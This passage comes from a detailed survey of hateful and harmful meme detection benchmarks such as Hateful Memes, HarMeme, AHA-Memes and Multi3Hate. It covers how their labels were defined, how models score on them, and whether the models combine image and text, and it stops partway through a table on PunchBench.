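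3. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change to the image or the words that would make it harmless.

The stock photos solved a copyright problem. They also made the memes look more alike, so a model couldn't use the style of a particular meme website as a clue.

The third step showed where the hate in each meme came from. If changing only the picture could make a meme harmless, and so could changing only the words, the hate came from the combination. If no new picture could make it harmless, the words were probably hateful on their own. Nearly all the memes with hate in only the picture or only the words were of this second kind.

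The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each. The table shows the make-up of the 1,000-meme test set.

| Type of meme | Share of the test set |
|---|---|
| Hateful through the combination | 40% |
| Hateful in the words or the image alone | 10% |
| Harmless, with the picture changed | 20% |
| Harmless, with the words changed | 20% |
| Harmless and unrelated to a hateful meme | 10% |

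Hateful Memes is not a representative sample of what people post. Real platforms have plenty of slurs and disputed cases, and very few harmless memes that are near copies of hateful ones. A model's score on the dataset therefore doesn't predict how many mistakes it would make on Facebook.

### A worked confounder set

Kiela and colleagues give the skunk meme one confounder of each kind.

| Version | Words | Picture | Correct label |
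|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "love the way you smell today" | Skunk | Mean |
| Picture changed | "love the way you smell today" | Roses | Harmless |
| Words changed | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Skunk | Harmless |

A classifier that receives only the words gets the same input for the first two memes, so it must give both the same label and will get one wrong. A classifier that receives only the picture has the same problem with the first and third. More training wouldn't help either classifier, because its input lacks the information that distinguishes the two memes.

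In the whole test set, 20% of the memes are not hateful but have the same words as a hateful one. If each of these has its own hateful partner in the test set, a classifier that sees only the words can't exceed 80% accuracy. That limit is high, and many of the scores below are under it.

The set also doesn't rule out every shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives one point for the compliment and one for the skunk, and flags any meme with two points. It would label all three versions correctly without relating the words to the picture. Getting the whole set right therefore shows that a classifier used both the words and the picture, but not that it did the "multimodal reasoning" that Kiela and colleagues say is required.

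### The first baselines and the winning entry

The best of Kiela and colleagues' own models had an accuracy of 64.7%, compared with 84.7% for people. Models that combined image and text in more advanced ways generally did better than simpler ones.

For the competition, Facebook used a new "unseen" test set of 2,000 memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), by the team that came fourth, explains that this set includes extra confounders chosen because a model called VisualBERT had got them wrong. These may not be hard for other models. The set also has a different balance, with only 750 hateful memes, so always answering "not hateful" gives 62.5% accuracy, about the same as the LLaVA scores that Van and Wu reported.

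The winning entry, *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), reached an AUROC of 0.845, while standard multimodal models had reached about 0.71. Zhu combined the predictions of four models and gave some of them extra labels for each picture. A Google service identified people and events, and another program labelled the race and gender of each face. Zhu reasoned that almost half of the hateful memes concern race or ethnicity, and that a few thousand memes are too few for a model to learn to recognise either. The extra labels helped two of the model designs but not a third. They could also lead a model to treat any meme that shows a particular group as more likely to be hateful.

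Another of Zhu's methods may have exploited the way the confounders were made. UNITER, one of the four models, had learned in earlier training to judge whether a caption matches a picture. Zhu reused this ability, treating "match" as "benign" and "no match" as "hateful", and the model's AUROC on the development set rose from 0.765 to 0.778. The sentence "skunks have a very particular smell" matches its picture, while the insult doesn't. If many of the confounders with changed words are plain descriptions like this one, a model can use mismatch as a shortcut for identifying hateful memes. The gain was small, and Zhu didn't test this explanation.

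### HarMeme and MAMI

Two other datasets are often used alongside Hateful Memes, but they test for different things. HarMeme contains 3,544 memes about COVID-19, labelled harmful or harmless, where the harm can be to an individual, a group or society as a whole. In Hateful Memes, Kiela and colleagues count an attack on a famous person as hate speech only if it concerns a characteristic such as religion or race. A meme that falsely accuses a named politician of spreading the virus could therefore be harmful in HarMeme but not hateful in Hateful Memes.

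MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification) is narrower, covering only memes that target women, but misogyny can include things that the definition of hate speech leaves out. GOAT-Bench's definition of misogyny, for example, includes shaming and objectification. A meme that reduces a woman to her body may not be violent, call her inferior or demand that anyone be excluded.

### Four recent models on HarMeme

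*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on the 354 memes of the HarMeme test set. Sharma and Patil chose the models in April 2026 from the top of the rankings for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam. Each model received the image, its text and a short definition of harm, and could answer only 1 (harmful) or 0 (not harmful).

| Model | Accuracy | Margin of error | AUROC | Harmful memes found | Harmless memes flagged |
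|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | ±4.3 points | 0.778 | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | ±4.8 points | 0.607 | 31% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | ±4.8 points | 0.584 | 25% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | ±5.1 points | 0.520 | About 19% | About 15% |

The margins of error are 95% ranges calculated for a test of this size. The last two columns are also calculated, from each model's accuracy and AUROC. When a model answers only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of the share of harmful memes it flagged and the share of harmless memes it did not flag. The published scores fit a test set with 124 harmful memes and 230 harmless ones.

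With that split, always answering "harmless" would give an accuracy of 65.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores clearly above this baseline. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within the margin of error of the baseline, and their scores differ by only four memes. Kimi K2.6 scores below the baseline.

Sharma and Patil's own classifier, MemePIVOT, scored 88.0%. Its nine-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison favours MemePIVOT. They trained it on labelled examples from HarMeme and tuned it on a validation set, while the general models got a single prompt and no examples. Sharma and Patil also had an interest in showing that trained classifiers are still needed. MemePIVOT's AUROC of 0.929 comes from graded scores, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs in the table.

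Training on the dataset's labels seems to matter more than the model's design. BERT, a much older language model, received only the memes' words, but after training on HarMeme it scored 75.8%, higher than three of the four general models, which also received the pictures. MemePIVOT did much worse on data unlike its training set, scoring only 61.1% on Hateful Memes after training on PrideMM, a collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement.

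It is also odd that Sharma and Patil used GPT-5.5 to label their new dataset, MemeCF, since the model missed most of the harmful memes in their test. Other models and human reviewers checked the labels.

Their other argument for a specialised classifier is cost. The four models used between 96,000 and 490,000 tokens on the 354 memes, which Sharma and Patil consider too expensive for moderating the whole internet. That may be true of checking every post, but it is less convincing for reported posts, since Meta already uses language models for many of its reviews.

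### Other zero-shot scores from 2026

*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the model's accuracy on three datasets.

| Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Explanations and labels together | 72.0% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Labels only | 75.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
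| ProKDA, their full method | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

ProKDA trains a model in three stages. The model first learns background facts about each training meme, drawn from Wikipedia, then the labels, and finally gets extra training on the memes it classified with the least confidence. Training the model to write an explanation before its label made it less accurate than training it on labels alone. Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters may stop them from answering about very hateful memes.

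The newest test found for this topic is in *MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), which reports zero-shot results on MemeMind, another dataset of harmful memes. GPT-5.5 was 77.9% accurate. When it called a meme harmful, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 57% of the harmful memes. Qwen3.6-plus called fewer memes harmful. It was right about 92% of those but found only 51% of the harmful memes. The two models' F1 scores match two in the paper that introduced MemeMind, so both papers may be reporting the same test runs. Neither paper tests models newer than GPT-5.5, though some are available.

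GPT-5.5 missed many harmful memes on both HarMeme and MemeMind, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, flagged far too many posts as sarcastic. The models may apply a broader definition of sarcasm than the annotators and a narrower definition of harm. A general weakness in combining images with text wouldn't explain why the errors go in opposite directions.

Gu and colleagues' own system gives some support for this. They extracted 2,541 rules from labelled training memes. One rule, for example, is that jokes normalising non-consensual sex are harmful. For each new meme, the system retrieves a few relevant rules, some that point to "harmful" and some to "harmless", and adds them to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on MemeMind from 73.2% to 87.0% without further training. A model that couldn't interpret the memes at all would presumably gain much less from rules about what counts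 as harmful.

Rules taken from MemeMind also raised the same model's accuracy on PrideMM, from 64.7% to 77.5%, so they don't just reflect one group's labelling habits. They may both define what counts as harmful and help the model identify what a meme implies.

### Right labels with wrong reasons

*Beyond Accuracy*, the August 2026 study that includes the "family trip in Mexico" meme, examined how models justified their labels. It tested LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now old, on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes development set.

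GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but its justification treated a harmless part of the wording as offensive and left out the phrase that compares the scene to a shooting range. LLaVA correctly labelled a misogynistic meme, but justified this with a quotation that isn't in the meme. An accuracy score would count both answers as correct.

All four models also missed the cruelty in a joke about a child with cancer. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku labeled a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

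These examples show that models can give a correct label with a bad justification, but the study reviewed outputs by hand and doesn't report how often this happened. The prompt also asked for the label first and the justification second, so the written justification can't have produced the label. It may be a poor explanation of a decision that was based on something else.

Zero-shot scores are low: GPT-4o mini found 51% of the hateful memes, and the other three models found between 34% and 38%. The prompt may be partly responsible. It included a sample answer to show the required format, and the label in that sample was "non-hateful", which could have pushed the models towards that label. Claude 3 Haiku's published precision and recall are impossible for a set of 250 hateful and 250 non-hateful memes, unless the model gave no usable label for roughly a quarter of the memes.

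Xu and colleagues measured the quality of explanations more systematically. Three master's students compared the model's explanations of hateful memes with human-written ones and rated them from 1 to 5. Before ProKDA training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 4.47 for readability but only 2.14 for soundness. After training, soundness rose to 3.67. At least for this model, then, fluency is a poor sign of whether an explanation is right.

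### Hateful Memes in the training data

At least one model tested in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, Lynx, was trained on the Hateful Memes data before its "zero-shot" test, and the closed models may have been too.

If a model trained on the dataset's test set, it may have memorised some of the answers. If it trained only on the training set, its score still belongs with those of fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on Hateful Memes by 12 points by training it on the labels alone, which suggests how much such training can help.

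Developers who remove Hateful Memes from their training data by name could still leave copies behind, because other datasets reuse the memes. GOAT-Bench contains 2,000 of them, and MemeCF has 1,554 with new annotations. A model may also recognise a joke without having seen the dataset, because the original jokes were circulating on Facebook before Kiela and colleagues put them on stock photos. This is less of a problem, since people also recognise old jokes.

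A high zero-shot score on Hateful Memes may mean that a model is good at detecting hateful memes or that it trained on the test, and for closed models, outsiders usually can't tell which.

### Comparing models with people

Papers often compare their scores with the human accuracy of 84.7%. The winning AUROC of 0.845 is close to that number but not directly comparable with it, because accuracy and AUROC measure different things. The test sets also differ, since Kiela and colleagues measured human accuracy on the original 1,000 memes and Zhu's score is for the competition's unseen set.

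ProKDA's accuracy of 83.5% is a fairer comparison, and the difference from the human figure is small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't show that a small trained model understands memes as well as people do, because training may also have taught it the annotators' consistent mistakes.

It is also unclear how well the human accuracy of 84.7% represents what people can do. Kiela and colleagues had new annotators, whom Zhu calls non-experts, label the test set in ten batches, and accuracy on each batch was between 83% and 87%. The correct labels came from three ratings per meme, with specialists deciding the hardest cases. The 84.7% therefore measures how often one person agrees with the result of a longer process. Some disagreements will be careless mistakes, and others reasonable differences about what counts as hate speech. Other researchers have since relabelled some of the memes,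 and *Beyond Hate* (2026) separates incivility from intolerance.

A model that scored 90% would match the labels more often than these annotators did. It might be better at interpreting the memes, or its training data might have included a copy of the dataset with the labels.

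## What does the label "hateful" measure?

A score on Hateful Memes measures how often a model agrees with the annotators, so its meaning depends on the rule they applied. Kiela and colleagues gave them a rule that resembles Facebook's own standards. Under this rule, a meme is hateful if it attacks people because of a characteristic on a fixed list.

### Choices inside the definition

The list covers race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, and disability or disease. It leaves out political opinion, age and occupation, so the label applies to a meme that compares immigrants to rats but not to one that compares socialists to rats.

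Dehumanising speech, claims of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mocking a hate crime all count as attacks. Attacking a group that commits hate, such as a terrorist organisation, doesn't count as hateful, but equating that organisation with an ethnic group does.

Kiela and colleagues counted the targets and types of attack in the development set's hateful memes. Race or ethnicity was a target in 47% of them and religion in 39%, compared with 5% for sexual orientation and 4% for gender identity. A model could miss every homophobic meme and lose only two or three points of accuracy. The most common attacks were comparisons with criminals (17%), negative stereotypes (16%) and mockery of hate crimes (14%). The written definition doesn't mention stereotypes, or expressions of disgust and contempt (7%), so the annotators seem to have applied it more broadly than its wording suggests.

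Some earlier researchers used the labels hateful, offensive and normal. Kiela and colleagues left out "offensive" because they thought its border with "hateful" was unclear and the resulting decision harder to act on. A recent test on text supports the first reason. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on posts that annotators had sorted into the three classes, and the model labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. But leaving out the label doesn't remove the border, because annotators still have to decide whether each offensive meme is hateful.

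Other definitions differ on what counts as hateful. The table adds the United Nations definition (quoted in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, 2025), Meta's platform policy (summarised in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, 2025), and the definition used for Dynamic, one of the text datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used.

| Definition | Possible targets | What counts |
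|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | People with a characteristic on the list | Violent or dehumanising speech, claims of inferiority, calls for exclusion, mockery of hate crimes |
| United Nations | A person or group, because of religion, ethnicity, gender or any other identity factor | Attacks, and also pejorative or discriminatory language |
| Meta's policy | People with protected characteristics, but not ideas or institutions | Direct attacks, including harmful stereotypes |
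| Dynamic | Marginalised groups, but not men, white people or heterosexuals as such | Intentional abuse, including support for hateful organisations |

Whether the sentence "Men are trash" counts as hateful depends on the definition. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) gave it to annotators as an example of hateful contempt, while the Dynamic definition excludes attacks on people just for being male. A model that labels the sentence "hateful" would therefore be correct under the AHA-MEMES rules but wrong under the Dynamic ones.

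### Rude tone and intolerant content

A single label also can't show whether annotators reacted to a meme's content or its tone. *Beyond Hate*, by Herrmann and colleagues, relabelled 2,030 of the Hateful Memes for incivility and intolerance separately. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to discredit a group.

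Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled every meme. After a session to align their interpretations, they relabelled the memes on which the experts had disagreed, and the majority vote decided the label. The experts agreed with each other on 88% of the memes for incivility and 90% for intolerance (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 and 0.78). The non-expert agreed with them on only 67% to 71%, with a kappa of about 0.4, so the experts' distinction may be sound but was hard to teach. Because two votes made a majority, the experts' agreement decided about nine in ten labels.

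The label "hateful" matched "intolerant" for 89% of the memes (correlation 0.76) and "uncivil" for 80% (correlation 0.59), so it clearly follows content more than tone. Both rates are less impressive given that labelling no meme hateful would match the original labels 65% of the time.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that tone adds little once content is known. Their published rates allow a closer check of this conclusion. The last column of the table is estimated from those rates and rounded to the nearest five points.

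| Tone and content | Share of the memes | Share of these labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 50% | About 5% |
| Uncivil but tolerant | 13% | About 20% |
| Civil but intolerant | 6% | About 60% |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 31% | About 85% |

Among intolerant memes, the polite ones were much less likely to be labeled "hateful". They hardly affect the overall match rate because there are only about 120 of them. Annotators may overlook polite prejudice more easily, or more of these memes may concern politics, which the original definition leaves out.

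Politics is the biggest exception to the match between "hateful" and "intolerant". Of the racist, sexist and religiously intolerant memes, 91% or 92% were labelled "hateful". Of the 63 politically intolerant memes, which deny the legitimacy of opposing views or call for eliminating political actors, only 35% were. That is the same rate as in the whole sample, so knowing that a meme is politically intolerant doesn't help to predict its label. The low rate reflects the dataset's definition of "hateful", which doesn't list political opinion, rather than a labelling mistake. Herrmann and colleagues accept that a platform could defend giving political intolerance lower priority, but complain that the dataset leaves this choice implicit. The complaint is a little unfair, since anyone who reads the definition can see the omission, though someone who sees only a published accuracy score can't.

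They also tested three models zero-shot on about 400 of the memes.

| Model | Accuracy on "hateful" | Accuracy on "uncivil" | Accuracy on "intolerant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 74% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 68% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68% | 56% | 58% |
| Always answering "no" (approximate) | 65% | 56% | 63% |

The two small models did little or no better than a program that never flags anything. GPT-5.1 did much better, although its prompt for hate listed the protected characteristics without explaining what counts as an attack. Its answers were therefore scored against labels from annotators who knew more of the rule than the prompt stated.

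### Missed memes minus false alarms

Two models with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes, so Herrmann and colleagues also report an error gap. This is the false negative rate (the share of harmful memes that a model misses) minus the false positive rate (the share of harmless memes that it flags), and it ranges from −1 to 1. A positive gap means that the model misses harmful memes at a higher rate than it flags harmless ones, and a negative gap means the reverse.

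| Model | Label used | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | Hateful | 75% | 1% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | Intolerant | 52% | 9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | Hateful | 58% | 4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | Intolerant | 36% | 9% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1, zero-shot | Hateful | 17% | 22% | −0.05 |

Herrmann and colleagues present the fall in the gap, from 0.74 to 0.42 and from 0.54 to 0.28, as a benefit of training on finer labels. But they trained and scored one version of each model on "hateful", and trained the other on the finer labels and scored it on "intolerant". So the smaller gap could mean that the training helped or that intolerance is easier to detect.

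A fairer comparison would score both versions on "hateful". Herrmann and colleagues ran this test but published only accuracy and F1, which imply a gap of roughly 0.5 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.2 to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. The improvement therefore seems real, but for LLaVA-1.6 it is smaller than the published figures suggest. Accuracy stayed at 73% for LLaVA-1.6 and fell from 77% to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the new labels apparently made the models more likely to flag memes without making them correct more often.

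A model can have a gap of zero and still be useless, for example if it misses half of the harmful memes and flags half of the harmless ones.

Training on the old and new labels together gave the best scores, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 82% on "hateful", two points above GPT-5.1. This lead is weak evidence because when Herrmann and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points, the model's average accuracy on their validation memes was only 68%, partly because some runs produced answers that the researchers couldn't read as labels.

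### A fixed definition in Arabic

AHA-Memes, published in July 2026, contains 5,000 memes from Arabic social media. Kmainasi and colleagues adopted the definition of "hateful" from Hateful Memes and spelled out two rules for borderline cases. Attacks on groups that promote hate do not count as hateful, and neither do insults that don't target a protected group.

Three native speakers labelled the memes after several rounds of training, during which Kmainasi and colleagues refined the guidelines. Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for hateful or not hateful, compared with 0.684 for Hateful Memes. It was 0.75 for the type of attack and 0.67 for the type of harmless meme, such as humour or sarcasm. The way the memes were chosen may have raised agreement. Kmainasi and colleagues picked the 5,000 from about 71,000 memes that a language model had first sorted into hateful and not hateful. If the model mainly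 flagged obvious hate, people would also find it easy to agree on.

Even this definition changed in translation. The English guidelines list caste and sex, while the Arabic ones list sect and social class and don't mention sex separately from gender identity. Someone reading the Arabic guidelines could therefore treat mockery of poor people as hateful where someone reading the English ones would not.

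The next table shows results on the 1,000 test memes. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the gap is the one Herrmann and colleagues use.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 66% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.711 | 46% | 6% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 0.643 | 32% | 4% | 0.64 |
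| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.628 | 28% | 3% | 0.69 |
| Gemini Flash, zero-shot | 0.499 | 10% | 1% | 0.89 |

Every zero-shot model missed more than half of the hateful memes, even though the prompt explained the difference between hate and general rudeness. GPT-5.1 had almost no gap on the English memes, but the prompts and memes also differed, so language may not explain the result.

Kmainasi and colleagues examined some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes. The model had interpreted the dialect and identified the picture correctly, but it classified veiled attacks on a sect, a religion or women as humour or satire. The memes it wrongly labelled hateful were crude jokes that the annotators had judged harmless. In these cases the model interpreted the meme correctly but separated hate from humour differently from the annotators.

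### The same memes in five countries

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) tested whether people in different countries label the same memes differently, which AHA-Memes can't show. The researchers took 300 memes on subjects such as religion, nationality and feminism, translated the words into four other languages, and had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judge them. Each meme got at least five votes per country, and the majority decided the country's label. All the annotators received the United Nations definition with examples.

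On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most, at 78%, and the United States and India least, at 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44%. Only the German annotators called hateful a meme that pairs a picture with the words "just in time for new year in cologne". The meme alludes to the mass sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute about refugees.

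Most of this disagreement would remain if nationality played no part, because individuals differ. Bui and colleagues pooled the votes from all the countries and drew random groups of five, and two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes. Nationality adds about 5 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 12 between the United States and India.

To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed, Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain individual cases. About 85% of the explanations concerned social norms, history, stereotypes or similar factors that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. The 85% figure may be too high, because asking people with ties to both countries why the countries differ encourages cultural answers.

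The table compares the annotators' labels with GPT-4o's answers to the English memes.

| Country | Memes labelled hateful | GPT-4o's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 75.8% |
| Germany | 59% | 72.2% |
| Mexico | 55% | 69.2% |
| China | 63% | 68.7% |
| India | 60% | 63.1% |

Bui and colleagues tested five models in 50 combinations of model, language and input, and in 42 of them the answers were closest to the American labels. The simplest explanation is that the models learned mostly from American material. The American annotators also agreed with each other slightly more than the other annotators did, which makes their majority label easier to match. A model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would score only 67% on the Indian ones.

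Telling the model which country to consider didn't help. It lowered GPT-4o's agreement with all five countries on the English memes by 1 to 4 points. Translating the prompt into a country's language didn't reliably change agreement with that country. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Putting a written policy in the prompt

If definitions of "hateful" differ, one remedy is to give the model the definition it should apply. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model trained to apply written policies, argues for this. A post that breaks one platform's rules may be allowed on another, so a model with a single built-in definition of hate can't serve both.

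Van and Wu put the Hateful Memes definition in their prompts and added that a meme can be hateful through the combination of image and text. They credit the prompt for their good results, but the simple prompts in their comparison were used with other, older models, so the improvement could come from the definition or from GPT-4o. They also added "evoking pain from historical figures", which wasn't in the annotators' definition.

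Paschalides and colleagues isolated the effect of providing a definition, though only for text. They ran seven systems on four hate speech datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition and label descriptions. Of the 28 comparisons, 8 showed a significant gain in agreement with the labels, 8 a significant loss, and 12 no clear change. The net change in agreement understates how many predictions changed. For the six systems built to choose between fixed answers, the definition changed between 3% and 28% of predictions. One of them, based on Qwen3.5-4B, changed its answer on 21% of the Dynamic texts, correcting 7% and making 14% wrong. Even the CoPE model agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets with the definition.

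Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, didn't reliably help either. On three of the datasets, it improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

These results don't prove that the models ignored the definitions. A model that follows the written rule exactly will lose points wherever the annotators departed from it, as they seem to have done with stereotypes in Hateful Memes. The rules that Gu and colleagues extracted from labelled memes may have raised accuracy so much more because they describe how annotators labelled memes in practice.

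The wording of a policy also affects how models apply it. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), accuracy on hate differed by about five points between two versions of the same policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested multimodal models on platform policies and found that the models' disagreements mostly came from different readings of the same policy rather than random variation. Even a prompt that contains the whole policy can therefore leave the model to decide what "dehumanising" covers.

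A test of whether models follow a policy needs labels for the individual rules as well as the verdict. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), experts split the published policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into single rules, then labelled which rules apply to each image-text case. If a model gives the wrong verdict, a tester can check which rule it misapplied.

### One definition or every vote?

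Researchers disagree about how to handle conflicting annotations. Some fix a definition, train people to apply it and measure how often a model matches their labels, as in Hateful Memes and AHA-Memes. This approach suits platforms, which have to apply the same rule to everyone and decide whether each post stays up.

The best objection is that people can interpret the same definition differently. The annotators in Multi3Hate all had the same definition, yet the five countries were unanimous on fewer than half of the memes. A majority label then presents one group's interpretation as if it were the rule. Defenders can reply that those annotators had only a short definition and some examples, and that the trained Arabic annotators reached a kappa of 0.91. That is a good reply about consistency, but three people who learned the rule together may share an interpretation that the public doesn't.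 The non-expert in *Beyond Hate* still disagreed with the experts on about three memes in ten after training.

The other position is to keep the disagreement as data. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a case study of how human labels vary, points out that most moderation benchmarks merge annotators' votes into one correct answer. A tester could instead keep the share of votes for each label, as with sentiment, and check whether the model's uncertainty is similar.

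The objection is that a share of votes does not distinguish careless mistakes from real insight. If a tester pooled the votes from all five countries, the Cologne meme would look harmless apart from some stray votes, although the Germans were the people most likely to understand it. Recording who cast each vote would largely solve this, because the German votes would stand out as a group. Random groups like those of Bui and colleagues can help estimate how much of the remaining disagreement is ordinary variation. A platform can still turn the votes into a decision by choosing a cut-off.

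Keeping every annotator's vote takes little extra work, since Kiela and colleagues had already collected several ratings for each meme before reducing them to one label. But annotators still need a shared definition of "hateful", because without one nobody can tell whether they disagree about the meme or about what the word means. Dataset creators can set one definition and still publish every vote.

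## Does a correct answer show that the model combined image and text?

A model can label a meme correctly without relating its picture to its words, because the words alone may be enough or because the same label is correct for most memes. The simplest check is to withhold the image. The score a model gets without it is the text-only baseline, which a multimodal model has to beat before anyone can credit its result to the picture.

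### Withholding the image

*MM-BIGBENCH* (2023) includes an early comparison of this kind. It tested Flan-T5-XXL, a language model, on only the words of each post. Two of the multimodal models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, add vision to the same language model, so the differences in accuracy give a rough idea of what vision contributed.

| Dataset | Flan-T5-XXL (words only) | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | InstructBLIP's gain over words only |
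|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 57.4% | 58.0% | 58.2% | +0.8 |
| Sarcasm | 71.4% | 72.0% | 73.1% | +1.7 |
| MVSA-Single | 64.8% | 66.3% | 71.6% | +6.8 |
| Twitter-2015 | 72.1% | 70.8% | 63.1% | −9.1 |

A small gain can mean that the words were enough or that the model failed to use the picture. On hateful memes the second explanation is more likely, because the dataset's benign confounders make the words alone a poor guide, and all three models did only a little better than guessing. On sarcasm the models may have detected most of what they could from the words alone.

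These models differ in more than vision. InstructBLIP's developers trained it to follow instructions about images, which could change how it answers any question. That might explain its large loss on Twitter-2015, where BLIP-2, which lacks this training, lost just over a point. Yang and colleagues also report each model's best result from ten prompts, so a difference of a point or less may come from the choice of prompt. Giving InstructBLIP the same posts with and without their pictures would have been a cleaner test.

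Even with vision, most of the other multimodal models didn't beat the text-only ones. Five of the six text-only models had a higher total score across ten datasets than 12 of the 14 multimodal models.

Training a model on one dataset twice, once with the words alone and once with both inputs, removes some of these doubts. Kmainasi and colleagues did this with MARBERTv2, an Arabic language model, on the memes in AHA-Memes. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 from the words alone and 0.730 when combined with an image model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the pictures, scored 0.711. Gemini was at a disadvantage because it had no training for the task, but a model can still reach 0.71 on this dataset without the pictures, so the same score from a multimodal model is no evidence that it used them.

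The result is very different on Hateful Memes. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the best classifier trained on only the words or only the image had a macro-F1 of 0.53, while the multimodal system scored 0.80. The system's more elaborate training probably explains some of that gap, but a gap this large suggests that the words alone were not enough.

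A small change in the total score can also hide many changes in individual answers. InstructBLIP's gain of 0.8 points on hateful memes is a net gain of four correct answers out of 500. With the images, the model might have corrected four answers and spoiled none, or corrected 100 and spoiled 96. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tracks how each prediction changes when the tester adds sound or video to a transcript. For Qwen2.5-Omni, both additions mainly helped the model detect sarcasm it had missed from the words alone, and this effect was clearer for sound.

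### Withholding the words

The opposite test gives a model only the picture, which is hard to do with memes because the words are part of the image. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, scored 12 to 17 points higher on Hateful Memes with the image alone than with the text alone, depending on the measure. This is probably because CLIP can read some of the printed words. BEiT, an image model that wasn't trained on captions, had a macro-F1 of only 0.50 on the same dataset in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. An "image-only" score on memes may therefore measure both inputs unless the words are erased.

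Tweets with a separate caption largely avoid this problem. On their dataset of posts with several images, Zhao and colleagues found that image-only systems had F1 scores of around 50% and multimodal systems were only slightly better than text-only ones. They suggest that most of the multimodal systems couldn't compare one picture with another because they were built for single images.

A model may score low on images alone because the picture gives too few clues to the sarcasm, and people may not recognise it either. *MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) tested this with 214 statements from German television shows. Annotators judged each statement from the transcript, the sound or the silent video, and no annotator judged the same statement in more than one form. People recognised sarcasm best from the sound, followed by the transcript and then the video. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with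 the transcript, with an F1 of 81.7, compared with 67.0 for sound and 60.5 for video.

So silent video was hardest for both people and the model, but the model got much less information from the speakers' voices than people did. The dataset is small and contains video clips rather than text-image pairs, but the same method would work for posts and would show whether people can judge a picture without its text.

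### The same picture with a reworded caption

A tester can also keep the picture and change the words. *PunchBench* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with 6,000 image-caption pairs, half of which contain a punchline, meaning a joke or sarcastic remark. For each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote one new caption that replaced words with synonyms, which should preserve the punchline, and another that replaced them with opposites, which should remove it.

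Ouyang and colleagues rewrote captions that contradicted themselves, so that models couldn't use the contradiction as a shortcut. One original caption combines "enjoy flying" with a complaint about legroom, so the model CogVLM2 could identify the punchline without the picture.

They also asked about the same material in several ways. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the questions about recognising a punchline.

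| Question | Guessing | Qwen2-VL-72B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
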